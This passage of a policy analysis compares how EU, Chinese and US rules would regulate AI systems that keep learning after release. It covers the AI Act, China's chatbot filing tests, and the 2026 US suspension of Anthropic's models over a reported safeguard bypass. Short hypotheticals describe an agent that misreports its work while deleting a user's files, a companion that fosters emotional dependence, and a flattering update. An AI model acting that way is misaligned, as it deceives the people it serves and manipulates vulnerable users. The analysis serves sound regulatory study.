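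It is debatable whether a nightly update counts as deliberate, because the company chose to let the model learn but did not choose what it would learn. If these updates count, the company would have to hold back any that materially changed the risks until they had been assessed. If they don't, it could release the change first and report it later. The stricter reading makes more sense, because otherwise a company could avoid the check by automating its updates. Signing the code has limited legal effect, however, and does not create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

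General-purpose systems can also end up doing high-risk work. In CERRE's example, a company that uses a general chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants changes the chatbot's purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It is less clear whether the company becomes a provider if staff only ask a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs. An AI agent might also start such a task itself while pursuing a broader goal, and CERRE considers the Act poorly suited to a purpose that nobody deliberately chose.

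If the original developer states that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, it is exempt from some duties to give documents and technical access to customers who do so anyway. Sutskever's company, SSI, could not easily make that statement while advertising a system that learns any job, because under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends partly on its sales material.

### Learning in public before approval

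A company may develop and test a system in its own laboratory without following the AI Act, but the Act covers testing under real-world conditions. It offers two routes for trying high-risk systems with real people before they go on sale.

The first is a regulatory sandbox under Article 57. The company and a public authority agree on a plan to develop and test the system for a limited time, with safeguards, which can include supervised use in the real world. Each EU country must have access to at least one national sandbox, alone or shared with others, by 2 August 2027. The AI Office may also open one for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. SSI might qualify as a smaller company because it has a small staff and no sales.

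The Act also lets some sandbox projects in the public interest reuse personal data collected for another purpose. The company must keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it at the end, though deleting it may not remove what a model has learned from it.

The second route, under Articles 60 and 61, is a real-world test outside a sandbox. The company must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority and get its approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the company can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

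Participants must give informed consent, with a limited exception for law enforcement, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified people must oversee the test. After a serious incident, the company must reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. It must also be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

That last condition would limit what a learning system could do. An employer can ignore a hiring tool's ranking and interview someone the tool rejected, but only until another person has the job. A medical system could recommend a drug dose for a doctor to check, but it could hardly give the drug itself, because nobody can reverse an injection.

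The condition applies to the system's decisions, and the Act does not expressly require the company to undo what the system learned. A participant who withdraws can ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data, but withdrawal does not affect activities already carried out. A company could argue that updating the weights was one of those activities. To prevent this, an authority could refuse to approve the plan unless the company kept earlier versions of the system and could return to them.

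Despite these gaps, a real-world test may be the legal route that best suits Sutskever's trainee. The system could learn on the job for up to a year, with people who had agreed to take part. The company would then have to stop the test and complete the assessment before selling the system for that high-risk job. If learning continued after the sale, the assessment would have to cover that learning too.

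Only high-risk systems can use this route. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, although developers often try new versions on public comparison websites or on a random share of users. It is unclear when such a trial counts as release.

### A later start and a grace period

Lawmakers planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

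| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Regulation 2026/1744 enters into force |
| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 August 2027 | National sandboxes must be running |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for sensitive purposes such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for regulated products, and new AI requirements must apply to machinery |

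The European Parliament and Council left Article 43(4) unchanged, so the exception for pre-determined learning will apply from the later dates. They also extended real-world testing to more regulated products, including medical devices.

Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect will not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The exemption for unchanged designs could be a loophole for systems that keep learning after release. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and argue a year later that its design, including its method of learning, was the same, even though its weights had changed almost completely. An authority could reply that the weights are part of the design.

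The authority would have the better argument if the system's behaviour had clearly changed. The company could not rely on Article 43(4), because without an initial assessment it would have had no opportunity to pre-determine the changes.

### Robots that learn in factories and homes

The Machinery Regulation covers products such as industrial robots and would also cover a robot that does housework. Makers can assess many machines themselves. But from January 2027, they will need a notified body, an outside assessor, to check safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if they follow every recognised standard. A safety function protects people, for example by stopping a robot arm when someone comes too close. If a self-evolving safety function is built into a larger machine, the notified body has to assess only that function.

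A factory arm might learn to grip unfamiliar objects while a separate frozen scanner stops it when a worker approaches. The part that learns has no safety function, so it would not trigger the compulsory outside assessment. This design is sensible and resembles the frozen backup controllers proposed for aircraft, but it should be easier to make safe because a factory arm can usually stop.

Whether the scanner keeps people safe still depends on what the arm learns. If the arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about half a metre before it does. If the arm learns to move faster or carry heavier loads and needs 0.6 seconds to stop, the person covers nearly a metre, and the unchanged scanner would react too late. The maker must therefore also set fixed limits on the arm's speed and load.

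The Machinery Regulation already has rules for machines that learn after release. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and a machine may not change its own settings while learning if that could create a hazard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within a defined task and area of movement.

A household robot is harder to approve because it has no fence around it and a toddler may be sitting behind it. A scanner that stopped the robot for every nearby object would leave it stuck beside a chair, so the maker would want the robot to distinguish children from furniture. If the robot used this ability to protect people and kept refining it in each home, a notified body would have to assess it. Before the first sale, that body would have to judge what the robot might learn in thousands of homes its maker had never seen.

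The maker could freeze the person detector and let the robot learn only where the plates go. Even then, the wording is unclear about whether a detector trained by machine learning and then frozen counts as self-evolving. Stopping is not always safe in a home, for example when the robot is lifting someone out of a bath. "Housework" may also be too vague to count as a defined task.

The 2026 amendments took most machinery questions out of the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a maker will not need separate assessments for an AI safety component under the AI Act and for the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, monitoring and incident reports, according to a summary by Northern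 Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026). Until machinery has its own AI standards, makers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

The AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over include Article 15, with its duty to control feedback loops, but not Article 43(4), which contains the exception for systems that learn. A robot maker will therefore have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's own definition of a substantial modification. That definition also depends on whether the maker planned the change and whether it affects safety, so the result may often be the same.

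Real-world tests of robots will also follow different rules. A new Article 60a lets each EU country decide whether to allow them. A country that allows them must require an agreed plan, consent and the same time limits, but the article omits the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions. The omission is realistic because a robot's mistakes can cause permanent injury, but it also removes a safeguard, so national authorities would need to set strict limits on speed, force and contact with children.

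### Trying to write a plan for any job

Suppose SSI wanted to use Article 43(4) for a system that could become a recruiter, an exam marker or a doctor. SSI might tell an assessor that the system studies each day's work overnight, updates its weights and runs a set of tests. This describes the learning process without specifying which changes will result. Promising that the system will improve at whatever its users ask would not pre-determine those changes either.

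SSI could do better by limiting the system's results. For example, it might promise that the system will never make more than a stated number of serious errors when marking mathematics exams, and test every update against that limit. Article 43(4) could reasonably cover this, because the assessor would know the task and the worst performance that SSI would allow. But the assessor couldn't use a limit for marking exams to judge how well the system would diagnose pneumonia.

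SSI could also list all the high-risk jobs in advance and have the system assessed for each. Moving between listed jobs would not change the system's intended purpose. But the system would have to meet the requirements for every job at the first assessment, before it had learned them. SSI could train it for all of them before release, but that would defeat much of the purpose of sending out a "15-year-old" to learn at work.

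EU law therefore accommodates a system that improves at a known high-risk job much more easily than one that learns new high-risk jobs. CERRE's proposed guidance could clarify how much improvement a provider may plan for, but it could not make it possible to assess a job that is not yet known. SSI would need a new assessment, or a real-world test leading to one, each time it wanted to add a high-risk job.

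Many other jobs need no such assessment. SSI would not need approval under the AI Act to release a system that learned to write software, plan deliveries or organise an office, although it would still have to follow the general-purpose model rules and privacy law. Keeping the system within those jobs would be the hard part. After a year of arranging shifts, it might have learned which employees arrive late and which ones their managers praise. A manager could then ask it whom to promote, and it might give a useful answer even though nobody had assessed it for that purpose.

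## China's registration of public chatbots before release

A company generally needs clearance from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before it can offer a chatbot to the public in China. The EU, by contrast, does not require prior approval for a general-purpose office assistant. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services, which produce text, images, audio or video, had completed the CAC's process, according to its *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026).

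### Who needs clearance

The CAC and six other government bodies created the registration requirement in July 2023 with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Under Article 17, a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The wording is vague, but it easily covers a chatbot that millions of people can use to discuss any topic.

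In practice, officials test the model and can refuse to give it a filing number, so "filing" works much like pre-market approval.

The Measures do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Regulators spelled out this exemption after public comments on an earlier draft, according to *Balance and Development*, an analysis from the law firm Han Kun (Duan, Cai and Jin, 2023). The exemption would matter for Sutskever's learner, which is supposed to join an organisation like a new employee. A hospital that let only its own staff use the system would probably not have to file it, however much the system learned there. If patients could talk to it too, the exemption would be much harder to claim.

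A company that builds an app directly on a model someone else has filed can use a lighter procedure called registration. The company applies to the local internet office and does not have to submit a security assessment report. Companies had registered another 955 apps and features by the end of October.

App stores help enforce the rules. Two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading store said it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services without the necessary permits, according to *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements* (Xie and Zhao, 2023). In April 2026, the CAC began a campaign whose first targets included missing filings. The first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products for various violations, according to *Has Your Company Filed Its AI?* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), an article by two lawyers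 at the firm Jincheng Tongda.

### Two rounds of review

Guangzhou's industry and information technology bureau describes the procedure in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing, Large-Model Filing and Registration*. A company gets a form from the provincial internet office, assesses its own model and submits the results, along with its privacy policy, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

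The company must provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one with them off. Officials can then see whether the model itself avoids bad answers or a filter blocks them. This is useful for a system that learns, because the model may change while the filter stays the same.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company can correct it and try again. If it passes, the national CAC does its own review of the documents and the technology. A company that fails this second round has to start the filing again.

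The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for either review, and the CAC's announcement does not report waiting times, so a company cannot tell from them how long clearance will take. The CAC cleared 446 services in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It cleared another 497 in the first ten months of 2026, including 133 in September and October, or about two a day.

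### The test and its pass marks

Companies and officials can use a detailed national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeded a February 2024 technical document, SAC/TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its drafters wrote it to support filing and registration. They included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, whose models are subject to the rules.

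The test begins with the training data. Before collecting material from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample and may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". The company checks again after collecting the data, then filters all of it before training.

The company also builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test the model's answers. The questions must cover 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, breaches of privacy and harm to someone's health. Another bank, of at least 500 questions, tests whether the model refuses questions it should not answer. A third, also of at least 500, tests whether it answers questions it should not refuse. This last bank includes questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a model cannot pass by avoiding every sensitive subject.

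Assessors then draw random samples:

| What they check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
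| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The questions concentrate on risky subjects, so the failure rate in ordinary conversation should be much lower.

A bigger weakness is that the 90% pass mark applies to the average over all the risks. The standard requires at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk, but only 20 on harm to physical or mental health. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a model that answered all 20 dangerously and did well on the rest would lose only about one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this.

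The company also writes its own test questions, and the standard encourages it to use a bank of risky questions to improve the model. If the company trains and tests the model on the same questions, a good score may show only that the model has learned those answers. The officials' own tests are the main protection against that.

### When a filed model changes

Chinese rules provide for changes to models after release, and sometimes require them. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that finds its service producing illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem by methods such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

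The standard requires the company to repeat its in-house safety assessment after every "important" update and keep the records. It does not define "important" or require anyone outside the company to test the new version. A company that updated its model every night could argue that no single update was important.

The in-house assessment would not take much work to repeat. For a service that handles only text, people have to check at least 4,000 items of training data and 1,600 answers. At 30 seconds each, this would take about 47 hours, or one day's work for six people. A large company could do it every day. But the pass mark does not depend on how well the model did before. A model that gave 30 unacceptable answers per 1,000 when it was first filed could gradually worsen to 100 per 1,000 and still pass every time.

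The Measures also require a company to update its filing when there are changes to report. Companies have to file the algorithm as well as the model. According to the Guangzhou guide, the algorithm filing includes the form of the service, its field of use, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment report. New weights could make the self-assessment out of date without changing most of the other details.

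The CAC recorded a change to only one service's filing in September and October 2026. Many more of the 1,245 services probably updated their models in that time, although some companies may have filed a new model as a new service. A recent extension of the filing for Apple's service added tablets and laptops to the devices the AI runs on, according to a headline accompanying Yicai's report on the November figures (2026).

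The rules are stricter for a company that changes somebody else's filed model. Zhu and Lü explain that writing new instructions for the model or connecting it to a store of documents does not normally affect its status. Substantial further training may require the company to make its own filing. Officials have published no numerical threshold, so the lawyers advise considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model has gained significant abilities, and who controls it.

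This gives a company a reason to let its product learn through stored notes. Such notes can improve a frozen model considerably, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem showed with a simulated bank. A Chinese company could probably add such a memory to a filed model without a new filing, even though customers would notice a much bigger difference than after many small weight updates.

The standard also requires companies to separate the computers or software environments they use for training from those that serve the public. This is meant to prevent data leaks and improper access, but a model that adjusted its weights during a conversation would be hard to fit with this rule. A company could more easily train a copy overnight and install it the next morning.

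After release, companies must watch for malicious inputs, run regular safety evaluations and employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. They must also back up their models and have a plan for restoring them. For models that run on users' own devices, they must send security fixes when the device is online and repeatedly remind users who have put off a major update, though users could still ignore the reminders.

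### Chat records as training data

A company that trains on what users type must keep records of the users' authorisation. It must also tell them prominently that it is collecting their inputs for training, and give them a convenient way to turn this off. If the control is in a menu, for example, users should be able to reach it within four clicks of the main screen.

China normally requires companies to get a person's consent before training on their personal information, and separate consent if the information is sensitive, unless another law provides an exception. Meta, by contrast, could rely on its legitimate interests to train on Europeans' posts. If a user tells a chatbot about their sister's depression, the Chinese rule as written gives the sister more protection, because the company would need her consent as well as the user's. The company would probably struggle to get her consent,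 so removing identifying details is more practical.

Alibaba tells users of Quark, its search and AI app, that it may train on their inputs, clicks and feedback after removing anything that could identify them. Users who object can contact the company and ask it to stop. This is less convenient than a switch four clicks away, and many people who would use a switch will never write to the company.

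In Legal Daily's *How "Mechanical Companions" Can Pass the Test of Ethics and Safety* (2026), the law professor Zhang Li argues that a general clause in the terms of service should not count as permission to train. Zhang wants companies to ask for that permission separately and let users withdraw it, delete their data or take a copy of it. But Zhang says that model parameters a company has produced lawfully do not simply belong to any one user. A user who withdraws permission may therefore be able to stop future training on their data but not remove what the model has already learned.

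### Companions and agents

Stricter rules for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Providers need separate consent to train on sensitive personal information from users' conversations, unless the law provides an exception. They must also let users copy and delete their chat histories.

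The rules prohibit "excessively catering to users" and encouraging emotional dependence. A companion service in China that used OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o might have broken the first prohibition. The rules would give a provider that trains on users' approval a legal reason to measure flattery before each release. OpenAI did not measure it before releasing the update in April 2025.

Companion services need a new safety assessment if new technology changes them significantly, and when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds are sensible because a small fault does more harm when it affects more people, even if the software has not changed. Switching on continual learning could well count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether anything the system learned afterwards would. The rules also support sandboxes where providers could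 test new technology, according to Guo (2026) in *New Rules on Human-like AI Interaction Services Take Effect*.

The companion rules exclude work assistants, customer service and educational tools if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction. Systems doing most of the jobs Sutskever has in mind would therefore fall only under the general rules. The services the CAC cleared in September and October 2026 included one companion service.

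AI agents that generate content for the public can require filing or registration, as other services do, according to Zhu and Lü. But the national test consists of questions and answers, while agents also take actions. An agent could describe its work in acceptable language while deleting files its user wanted to keep.

### Official aims and outside criticism

The Measures' stated purpose is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's rights. They call for "tolerant and cautious" regulation that gives equal weight to development and security. Exempting research and internal use supports development, but it also means the rules don't require anyone to examine a powerful system until its developer offers it to the public.

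CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the standards mainly as a response to leaders' fears that AI will produce content the Communist Party finds objectionable. Zou and Zhang likewise write that the Measures focus particularly on the safety and security of content. The distribution of test questions supports this reading, although the list also includes privacy, discrimination and health. It does not name help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which would have to come under a general item for other illegal content.

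This focus also helps explain how the CAC can clear about two services a day. Its assessors can judge whether an answer is acceptable without checking whether the system is good at medicine, accounting or any other job. The Chinese filings show that a government can require prior clearance for general-purpose AI without stopping its release, but they provide much less evidence that a government could check the competence of a system that keeps learning new jobs.

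CSET doubts that companies will follow the standards closely while racing to release new models. It also criticises delays in publishing the standards, which make it harder for outsiders to judge them. Officials dealt with 14,000 products in the 2026 enforcement campaign, which shows that they are willing to act but also suggests that many companies had ignored some of the rules.

Some Chinese scholars have criticised the approach too. Qin (2024) argues in *Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models* that it was developed around an earlier kind of AI and does not yet fit large models that support many applications. Registering each app separately partly addresses this problem, because officials then know which products use a model.

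Chen Zihan, writing in Legal Daily's *Extending the Norms of AI Governance* (2026), points out that a companion chatbot's messages can together manipulate a user even if each one is acceptable. Better test questions would not solve this problem. Chen wants regulators to look at how a product interacts with people and what its designers want it to achieve. If a chatbot learned that one user replied most often when lonely, it might start sending kind messages every evening and discourage the user from going out, even though no single sentence would fail the test.

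## US government decisions on releasing frontier models

The United States has no equivalent of China's filing requirement for chatbots. In June 2026, however, the federal government decided who could use the newest models from the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI. These were frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence. Congress had passed no law requiring either company to get permission before releasing a frontier model.

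### Eighteen days under an export order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for selected organisations to use in defending computer systems.

On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos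 5*.

The government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that the method was narrow and revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if the government applied the same standard to everyone. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the law to set out a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

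Anthropic found in later tests that older and weaker models, including a Chinese one, could do what Fable 5 had done in the report that worried officials. This is good evidence that the reported method added little danger. It doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe in general, because another method might have reached more of the underlying model's abilities, which Anthropic describes as greater than any other model's. The government published no evidence that anyone had found such a method.

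On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026) that it was unclear what the company had done to satisfy the government. Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

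Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stops the method in question more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified withdrawing the model.

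Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly report serious ways around its safeguards and serious patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will help develop a voluntary testing standard for the industry.

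The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. They would consider how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The bypass in the June report would score low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same things. An agreed scale could help officials decide when a suspension is justified.

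The promise of early access would work less well for a system that learns after release, because the system could gain dangerous abilities without its developer having a new model to submit.

### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The department can send such a letter confidentially and without warning. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the order, doubts that the law supports it.

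The department relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, although its order covered foreign nationals from every country. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on new technology essential to national security.

Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can legally count as exporting it, and sharing a model's weights would probably qualify. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, and the department has treated cloud computing, where customers also use a company's computers remotely, as a service outside these rules.

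The government might reply that a foreign company can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. According to the essay, the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner a finished program inside the United States does not count as exporting its source code, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from the program to the code. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

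The order named the two models but no version, so it would presumably have still applied if their weights had changed. This makes it easier to control a system that keeps learning, because officials don't have to prove that each update creates a new product. But permission given by name could also remain in force after the system changed, unless the government attached conditions about updates.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

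Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 while the administration developed a way to test new models. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

OpenAI agreed to stagger the rollout of GPT-5.6. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that customers needed government clearance to use the model from 26 June. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that about 20 organisations took part in the preview. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to The Information.

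CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had then lifted the restrictions and that OpenAI planned a general release for the next day. The limited preview therefore lasted about 13 days.

### Approval without a rulebook

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who studies drug regulation, and Carson Ezell define approval regulation in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Under this approach, a regulator requires a company to test a product and uses the results to decide whether the company can take the next step, such as selling it.

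GPT-5.6 came close to meeting that definition. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the request, but it had just seen the government force a rival's models offline. Fable 5 is a better example of suspension, since the government intervened three days after Anthropic released it. But to bring it back, Anthropic had to satisfy officials about its safeguards, much as an applicant for approval would.

The process lacked three things that a company can normally expect from an approval system. The first was published criteria. OpenAI pointed out that it was releasing GPT-5.6 before the government had finished its standards. By contrast, a company filing a chatbot in China knows that 90% of its sampled answers must be acceptable. Secrecy is sometimes justified, because details of how to bypass a safeguard could help attackers, but the government could publish how serious a bypass must be without explaining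 how any particular one works.

There was also no public deadline, so Anthropic had no date by which to expect an answer and its customers could not plan for the models' return. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, an authority normally has 30 days to object to a plan for a real-world test. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that the government can remove a model "at a moment's notice" and advises them to prepare.

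The third was a clear route of appeal. Anthropic recovered its models through negotiations with senior officials. A court could still rule on the export order, but a lawsuit is a slow remedy when a model has been withdrawn from hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI had even less to challenge because it had complied with a request rather than an order.

These gaps would be more serious for a system that learns after release. Anthropic could respond to one known problem by adding one classifier, but a company whose system changed every night would also need to know which changes could lead to another suspension, and whether a clearance given in June still applied in September.

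### What present law requires after release

An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Still, no federal statute requires a developer to get approval for a general-purpose model, or to have it reassessed after it learns from users.

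California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models. The laws cover transparency, companies' safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They can reveal what a company is doing, but they do not require it to get a state's permission before releasing a model.

California's SB 53 deals most directly with changes to existing models. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer must also explain in its safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law could cover a model that learns after release, but the developer would choose how to measure the change, including whether to compare each version with the original or only with the previous one.

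The state laws also focus on catastrophes. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California's law and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident. If an AI doctor learned a mistaken rule about drug doses and harmed 200 patients, one at a time, in different hospitals, that might not count as a single incident.

### Four proposals for federal law

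By December 2026, Congress had three proposals that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic had also circulated a draft, which the news site The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What happens before release | How the government could block a model |
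|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations with a federal licence | The developer reports on new or substantially modified models | An emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The developer needs approval | Refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government staff working inside the companies | The model must meet federal safety standards | The Commerce Secretary can stop its release |
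| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who need no licence | No general requirement for approval | Prove an imminent catastrophic risk in court |

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he argues that Congress should not repeat its mistake of letting social media companies regulate themselves. Hashim and colleagues see MONITOR as putting the administration's current approach into law.

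The bill would at least give companies a legal process. Anthropic's draft would make it hardest for the government to act, because a court would have to agree that a catastrophe was imminent. This requirement would protect a company from a mistaken suspension like the one Anthropic believes it suffered. But a system that learns after release might become dangerous gradually, and officials could struggle to prove imminent danger before it caused harm.

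In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the first detailed text of FRONTIER, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July version would have overridden the three states' laws. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two proposals in Congress.

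The July version provides for a hearing on an emergency order, places the burden of proof on the Commerce Secretary and allows a court to review the order, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). None of these protections were set out for Anthropic in June.

### How the bills would treat later learning

Neither Hashim and colleagues' account of MONITOR nor The Next Web's account of Anthropic's draft describes a rule for systems that learn after release. If MONITOR required approval only before the first release, a company could let its model learn freely afterwards. But if every update counted as a release, a company whose model updated nightly would need approval every night. To be useful for such systems, the bill would have to make clear which updates, if any, need approval.

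The July version of FRONTIER comes closer to covering models that learn after release. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing work, and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A model could therefore come under the law after its release. For example, if a developer trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then used 10²³ a day to train it on what it learned from users, the model would reach the threshold after 200 days. It is less clear whether learning on a customer's own computers would count, since the text refers to changes that "the developer applies".

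The developer must also report before deploying a substantially modified model. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed", such as letting customers fine-tune it or adding a new feature. Switching on continual learning would probably qualify, but the thousands of updates that followed might not. Even if they changed the model far more, the company would still be offering it in the same way.

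The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write more precise criteria. It could solve much of the problem by requiring a new report whenever a model's dangerous abilities had grown by a set amount since the last report. Without such a rule, FRONTIER would regulate what a model learned much less effectively than the decision to let it learn.

The bill also treats unauthorised changes to a model's weights as a critical safety incident. This is clearly meant to cover someone who breaks into a developer's computers. It is harder to apply to a troll who teaches a chatbot to be abusive through ordinary conversation, because the company has authorised the chatbot to learn from users, though not to become abusive.

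Some of the bill's size thresholds would benefit Sutskever's company, SSI. Only developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. SSI may meet the spending threshold, but it has no product to sell. It could release a very capable learning system before those duties applied, and would have 90 days to comply after passing both thresholds. Licensed evaluators would examine only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

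The SAFE AI draft contains the idea best suited to continual learning. It would let CAISI make companies set and follow "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". This seems to have been written for a different problem, and Hashim and colleagues read it mainly as a way to stop AI systems from improving AI research too fast without people in control. But it could also work as a drift limit. For example, CAISI might let a system improve at medicine at any speed, but require the company to pause learning if the system's score on a test of cyberattack skills rose by more than two points in a month.

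The draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. None of the proposals had passed by early December. Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

### A drug regulator for AI

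In 2023, OpenAI publicly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Congress that the United States should create something like the FDA for AI. Carpenter and Ezell examined what makes FDA drug approval work and whether frontier AI has the same features.

| What approval needs | Why drugs usually provide it | The difficulty with frontier AI |
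|---|---|---|
| A product the regulator can identify | A drug is a particular molecule | Developers and customers can keep modifying a model |
| Known companies | Drug development is costly, and patents identify the owner | Smaller companies may be able to build or modify models cheaply |
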